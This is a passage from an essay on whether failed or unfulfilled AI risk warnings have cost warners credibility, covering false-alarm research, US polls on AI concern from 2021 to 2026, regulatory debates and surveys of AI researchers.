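But LeClerc found an exception in an earlier version of the experiment. When the chance of freezing was between about 17 and 23%, salting was the better choice, yet students who saw the probability salted less than students who saw only a temperature. They apparently thought a one-in-five chance was too small to spend money on. Many AI warnings concern probabilities in this range or below it, so stating the probability may persuade fewer people to act than leaving it out.

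One way around this is to compare the risk with a normal level. LeClerc gives the example of smoking, which by one estimate carries only a 1.25% risk of lung cancer but makes the disease almost six times as likely. Such comparisons get more attention, but they can also make people too cautious. They also require a known normal level, and there isn't one for the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe.

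### Near misses and explanations

Sometimes a danger is real but misses the warned area, as when a hurricane turns north or a tornado touches down two miles outside it. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note from the Warning Research Centre at University College London, says the public can find it hard to tell such a near miss from a false alarm. It advises officials to explain why each happened, routinely include uncertainty in their warnings, and acknowledge what they don't know.

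People seem to care whether a false alarm had good cause. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not develop as expected, while 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of the second group spoke of lies. However, the two groups did not clearly differ in how they responded to tornadoes. Research on car warning systems, which LeClerc cites, provides better evidence that explanations help. It found that people tolerated false alarms better if they could recognize the cause.

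Sirens that go off for no reason can make people much more likely to ignore later warnings than a storm that misses. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, the evacuation siren sounded falsely eight times. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site on higher ground and found that "nobody's coming up", as he told Nautilus for *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. In July 2012, guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee ignored an alarm set off by three intruders because the plant had hundreds of false alarms every month.

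The people of South Carolina could see on television that Fran was a real hurricane, while the residents of Carnation had only a siren. Being able to check a warning seems to matter in the laboratory too. In experiments with alarm systems, people ignored many alarms when no more than half were genuine, but they ignored far fewer when they could check whether an alarm was valid.

AI developers could use this. When Anthropic warned about Claude Mythos, software companies could look for the flaws in their own code, which gave people some reason to keep listening even though no disaster followed at once. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face also gave the public an account of what had gone wrong and why. OpenAI explained its reasoning about GPT-2 too, but people later remembered mostly the headline. GPT-2 also wasn't a near miss, since it didn't almost cause a disaster. An explanation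 helps only if the danger was there, and people will soon question a speaker who calls every failure a near miss.

### Dangers without a track record

Lim and colleagues' findings about tornado warnings are hard to apply to AI warnings. The people they surveyed lived in counties that averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and each warning turned out true or false within an hour or so. People there also know that tornadoes exist, because they have seen the damage. Human extinction has no precedent, and warnings about it often have no date by which anyone can judge them. Listeners have little evidence to use except what happened after other warnings from the same people.

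This could make false alarms more damaging for AI than for tornadoes. Someone who ignores tornado sirens may start heeding them after a tornado hits the next town, but if the first true AI warning is about a catastrophe, people may not get another chance to respond. Alerts about rare events may also reassure people when nothing follows. *Underestimating terrorism threat*, a theoretical paper by de Vries, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz, examines how terrorism alerts can lead the public to underestimate the risk of an attack.

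There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect for AI. Tornado warnings come from a single weather service, whereas AI warnings come from many people who disagree with each other, so a listener can distrust one person and believe another. Each household decides whether to shelter from a tornado, but only governments and a few companies can limit the training of AI models. Officials can also spend months examining the evidence for a warning before they act.

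Warnings about new technologies are a closer comparison, though researchers have studied them less. The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, about subjects including the pesticide DDT, fluoride in drinking water, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. With 30 to 50 years of hindsight, he sorted the true warnings from the false alarms and looked for features that could have distinguished them at the start, such as who first raised the alarm, what biases its main backers had and how the media covered it. Mazur believes that false alarms damage regulators' credibility and make the next risk harder for them to deal with. That is plausible, but his study was not designed to measure how much trust the false alarms destroyed.

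People judging AI warnings do not have those decades of hindsight, and nobody can compile a long record of extinction forecasts. They can compile one for smaller claims that can be checked sooner, such as what the next model will be able to do, when criminals will start using it and how much damage they will cause. Someone who is often right about these may still be wrong about extinction, but deserves more of a hearing than someone who has never made a forecast that could be proved wrong.

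## Whether AI warnings have lost their audience

Americans' worry about AI fell for a while after 2023 by some measures, but by 2026 it was back at about its 2023 level, even though powerful models kept coming out without a disaster. This is some evidence that failed alarms haven't taught the public to ignore warnings about AI. But people can be afraid of AI and still distrust those who warn about it, for example because they think everyone who does is trying to sell something. Lawmakers and technical people may also react differently from the public, since they have other interests at stake and technical people can check some of the claims themselves.

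### Public worry since 2021

Three polling organizations have each repeated a question about AI in surveys of Americans over several years. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and it later asked smaller samples the same question. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good.

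| Percentage of US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | – | – | 46 (April), 43 (November) | 36 (late in the year) | 37 (March), 43 (June) | – |
| AI does more harm than good | – | – | About 40 | – | 31 | Nearly 40 |

Pew's figure jumped between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. In those months, ChatGPT became popular and the pause letter and extinction statement appeared, so the product, the warnings or both could have caused the jump.

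The YouGov figures are the best sign of a cry-wolf effect. According to MarketingProfs, concern about extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, when YouGov surveyed 1,110 adults. The drop is too large to be sampling error. It gives some support to Kevin Roose's remark in December 2024 that people were starting to discount the safety advocates' predictions.

But the April 2023 survey probably caught worry at a peak. The pause letter had been in the news for only a few days, and YouGov had first asked the same people about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, which 69% supported. Gallup's much broader measure dipped too. In 2023 around 40% thought AI did more harm than good, according to Tech Brew (2023). Semafor describes two years of improving attitudes after that, before the share rose from 31% to nearly 40% in 2026. Failed warnings about extinction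 would not easily explain why people became more relaxed about AI in general, but getting used to ChatGPT might. (Pew's figure slipped by only two points between 2023 and 2025, and GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research, found mixed evidence on how attitudes were changing.)

If false alarms had done lasting damage, concern should have stayed low until a true alarm came. But concern seems to have risen again in the first half of 2025, well before the break-ins and outages of 2026. YouGov (2025) reported an increase from 37% to 43% between March and June, though this is barely more than chance could produce, since the June survey included only 1,112 people.

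The sharpest rise since then has been among young people. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Many of them were still at school when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. A cry-wolf effect requires people to remember the earlier warnings, and part of the audience in 2026 had never heard them.

### What the polls of autumn 2026 measured

The highest figure for fear of extinction comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found 73% of Americans very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov's figure in 2025 was 43%, but the two do not form a trend because YouGov asked about AI actually ending the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about a possible threat, which is much easier to be concerned about.

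The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may be very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible, while someone who thinks extinction is likely may feel resigned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Our World in Data), takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is probably right, but the question does not measure how likely they think it is.

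Roser compared five surveys of people's general view of AI, and in each one more people were negative than positive. The size of the gap depended on the wording, especially on whether people could choose a middle answer. In Pew's survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac's question in March had no middle answer, and 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% said it would do more good than harm.

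Roser used only surveys with random samples and left out panels that anyone can join, because they can produce badly wrong results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% with a random sample. YouGov's panel is of the kind he excluded, but its figures may still show changes over time if any bias stays about the same from one survey to the next.

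In September 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to a survey of 2,140 people reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The survey was run by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The July attack on Hugging Face probably had little to do with the 64% figure, because Pew Research Center had already found 63% in February, as reported in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

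Many people also still support the main demand of the 2023 letter, though how many depends on the alternatives a survey offers. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, organized the pause letter and so has an interest in the result. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

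Few people treat the danger as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, and about 2% expected extinction and included it. About 7% of those who expected extinction therefore ranked AI in their top two, only slightly more than the roughly 5% of other voters who did.

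A cry-wolf effect could look like this, with people repeating the warning to a pollster but no longer acting on it. But they may never have acted on it, and without answers to the same question from 2019 or 2023, the survey cannot show whether their sense of urgency has declined.

### Trust in the people who warn

Many of the best-known warnings come from the heads of AI companies, whom most Americans distrust. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 45% had no trust in them, 29% had not much and 3% had a lot. Unfulfilled warnings might have contributed to this distrust, but it dates back to at least 2023. In August of that year, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Four in five adults also told Gallup in 2023 that they did not trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share who did trust them was 27% in 2026, lower than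 the year before but no lower than in 2023.

Scientists who work on AI do badly too. In 2024 the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked people about three groups of scientists:

| Share who agree that they are | Scientists in general | Climate scientists | AI scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 70% | 62% | 49% |
| Trustworthy | 59% | 54% | 28% |
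| People who share my values | 36% | 38% | 15% |

*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, a study of a panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025, found the same order. AI scientists scored lowest mainly because people thought their work was causing unintended consequences. The ratings changed little during the study, according to a summary by the blog Daily Protein Science.

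Distrusting AI scientists because their research has dangerous side effects is close to the opposite of a cry-wolf effect, since people who hold this view agree with much of the content of the warnings. Their distrust may still weaken the next warning if the public doesn't distinguish researchers who build powerful models from those who campaign against them.

Bryson Gillette came closer to measuring trust in the people who warn by asking whom people trusted most for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities, international bodies and researchers at non-profits were among the most trusted, but one in five people trusted nobody. That share was 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. So trust can fall even as worry rises, and polls on worry would not show it.

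Jones writes that exaggerated claims have left people unsure what to believe, and that when companies ask for regulation, people begin to suspect them of wanting to burden their rivals. He gives no data for this, though he cites a survey in which 89% of the public wanted regulation. That result is consistent with distrust, since people can want an industry regulated because they don't believe what its companies tell them.

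### GPT-2 and the pause letter in legislative debates

Opponents of AI regulation often bring up GPT-2 or the pause letter in articles and on panels. It is much harder to find a lawmaker who gave either as the reason for rejecting a bill.

The biggest fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophes. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected real ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues had made a similar complaint about the pause letter. Calling a danger hypothetical means that evidence for it is missing, not that earlier warnings proved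 false, although years without a catastrophe do make a danger look more hypothetical.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. On its face, his objection was that the bill covered too little. He argued that it applied only to the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give people a false sense of security.

Newsom's stated reason for vetoing the bill may not have been his real one. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it, and his veto message noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. A year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This record makes it more likely that he was worried about the cost to a local industry than that he had stopped believing in the danger.

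In Washington, the clearest case came in August 2025, when David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two of Trump's advisers, used the disappointing launch of GPT-5 to declare the pessimists wrong. But the launch cannot have caused the administration's policy, which was set months earlier. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety in January. In February, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that governments should be suspicious when big companies ask for safety rules. Earlier failed alarms may have made this policy easier to defend, but Vance mainly talked about economic growth, American leadership and the motives of large companies.

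Congress also remained interested in regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote is weak evidence that senators believed in extinction risk, since many cared more about protecting children, musicians or the rights of their states. The actions of Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the two senators who had written to Mark Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak, are more telling. In September 2023 they called for an independent body to license advanced models. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing, although nobody had shown that LLaMA had done much damage since the leak.

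Voters' priorities may explain more of the inaction than disbelief does. In 2026, 65% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. But politicians risk little by ignoring them if only 6% of voters count AI among their two main issues.

### The US model rules of 2026

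In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require licensing. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described these events as a licensing system in practice. Some safety groups had asked for licensing in 2023, and their critics had treated the idea as an absurd overreaction.

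In June the government acted as if it believed Anthropic's April warning that models of this class could have severe consequences for national security, but officials may have had other motives. They had quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in the year over surveillance and unsupervised drones, so the order to withdraw its models could have been partly a punishment. The request to OpenAI makes punishment less likely to be the whole explanation, since OpenAI had accepted the government's terms when Anthropic refused them. Governments also use export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, above all China, and they can do so because they think a model is valuable, without thinking it could escape anyone's control.

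Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between these motives. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government would not disclose how its framework works. Still, officials who had learned to ignore every warning about AI would have had little reason to build a testing system.

Trump continues to reject a general slowdown. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press article (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), reports his stated reason, which is that China would gain an advantage. It also notes that leaders of the main AI companies were by then asking for a slowdown themselves. Trump could believe their warnings and still refuse if he expects China to build the same systems anyway.

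### Researchers and open-model developers

Katja Grace and her colleagues have surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences about the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

| Year | Researchers who replied | Median probability | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 70% |

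The GPT-2 affair happened between the first and second surveys, and the pause letter between the second and third. Neither seems to have turned researchers in general against the idea that AI could be dangerous, and support for safety research grew substantially. But most invited researchers did not reply, and those who find the subject silly may have been the least likely to answer. The last survey was also in October 2023, too early to capture any reaction to the uneventful years that followed.

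Surveys of the public include some technical people, but their results conflict. YouGov found that 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all respondents. In Bryson Gillette's survey, however, people who worked in AI were the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%. Even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so at least some must have supported both. Because respondents could support contradictory proposals, the survey is a weak guide to what they want.

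Developers of open models have the strongest reasons to remember the old warnings, since the proposed compute limits would have outlawed much of their work. Some have become more hostile to such warnings. Students copied GPT-2 because OpenAI had withheld it, and LeCun still dismisses the dangers of open AI as overstated. More than a hundred companies signed the letter supporting open weights in the summer of 2026. But many of them sell chips, cloud computing or products built on open models, and would have had good commercial reasons to sign even if nobody had ever raised a false alarm.

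Others have come to take the warnings more seriously. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, asked in October 2026 whether he had been wrong about the cyber risks of open models, after the run of critical software flaws that month. OpenAI and Meta tested their latest large open models for severe risks before publishing the weights, which Meta had not visibly done for Llama 4. They may have done so partly to protect their reputations or satisfy regulators, but the warning that a release can't be undone still influenced them, even after the weaker Llama models had turned out to do little harm.

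### A statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, published a statement declaring that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organizers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. The Next Web reported on the statement in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. By 24 November the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

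The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Both groups object to Anthropic, but for different reasons. A safety researcher may think Anthropic is right about the danger and is making it worse, while an accelerationist may think the danger is imaginary and that Anthropic exaggerates it to sell its models or to get rules that hurt competitors. Since a signatory may believe the warnings or reject them, the number of signatures doesn't show how many technical people have stopped listening.

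It does show that Anthropic has a credibility problem with people who share its fears, but "crying wolf" does not describe that problem well. The villagers in the fable stop believing the boy because no wolf comes. Anthropic's critics within the safety movement think a disaster is coming and accuse the company of creating the danger, so a disaster would confirm their criticism instead of restoring their trust.

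### Party politics

Party politics has begun to shape who worries about AI, and it explains some of the recent polling better than a cry-wolf effect would. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had seen the same warnings and no catastrophe follow, so concern should have fallen in both if failed alarms were the main influence.

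A more likely cause is that a Republican president has promoted AI and resisted regulation, so attitudes to AI increasingly follow attitudes to him. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. But majorities of both parties in AP-NORC's survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) still concluded that AI was not a polarized issue, except that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

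That exception matters for future warnings because if Republicans come to see scientists who warn about AI as opponents of their party, they may dismiss the warnings however accurate the scientists' past forecasts were. If the movement blamed its old mistakes for this, it would try to fix the problem with more careful forecasts, which would not help much. At present, 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, so neither has yet made the issue its own.

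### How to detect a loss of credibility

A survey would give better evidence if it asked the same people every year how much they trust safety campaigners, company heads and independent scientists on AI, and checked whether their answers changed after a forecast failed. None of the surveys described here did so.

An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give half of a random sample a short, accurate account of what happened after the warnings about GPT-2, GPT-4 and Llama, and the other half an unrelated article. Everyone would then read the same new warning and say whether they believed it and what they wanted the government to do. If the first half believed it less, reading about the earlier warnings would be the cause, since chance decided who read about them.

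Suppose 80% of people normally respond to a warning and the reminder lowers that to 75%. The researchers would need about 1,100 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of statistical significance. The two halves together would be about as large as the sample AP-NORC interviewed in September. The researchers would need about 31,000 people in each half to detect a drop of 0.9 percentage points, which was enough in the earlier example to raise the threshold for a worthwhile warning tenfold.

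The best evidence that lawmakers have stopped listening to AI warnings would be a lawmaker who supported a restriction, saw that the harm did not occur, and changed sides even though their voters and donors had not. Jack Clark comes closest, because GPT-2 made him doubt the case for licensing AI, but he helped write the GPT-2 warning and so was never part of its audience. Technical people would be the easiest group to study, since Grace could survey the same researchers again in later years and ask whose forecasts they rely on and which failures changed their minds.
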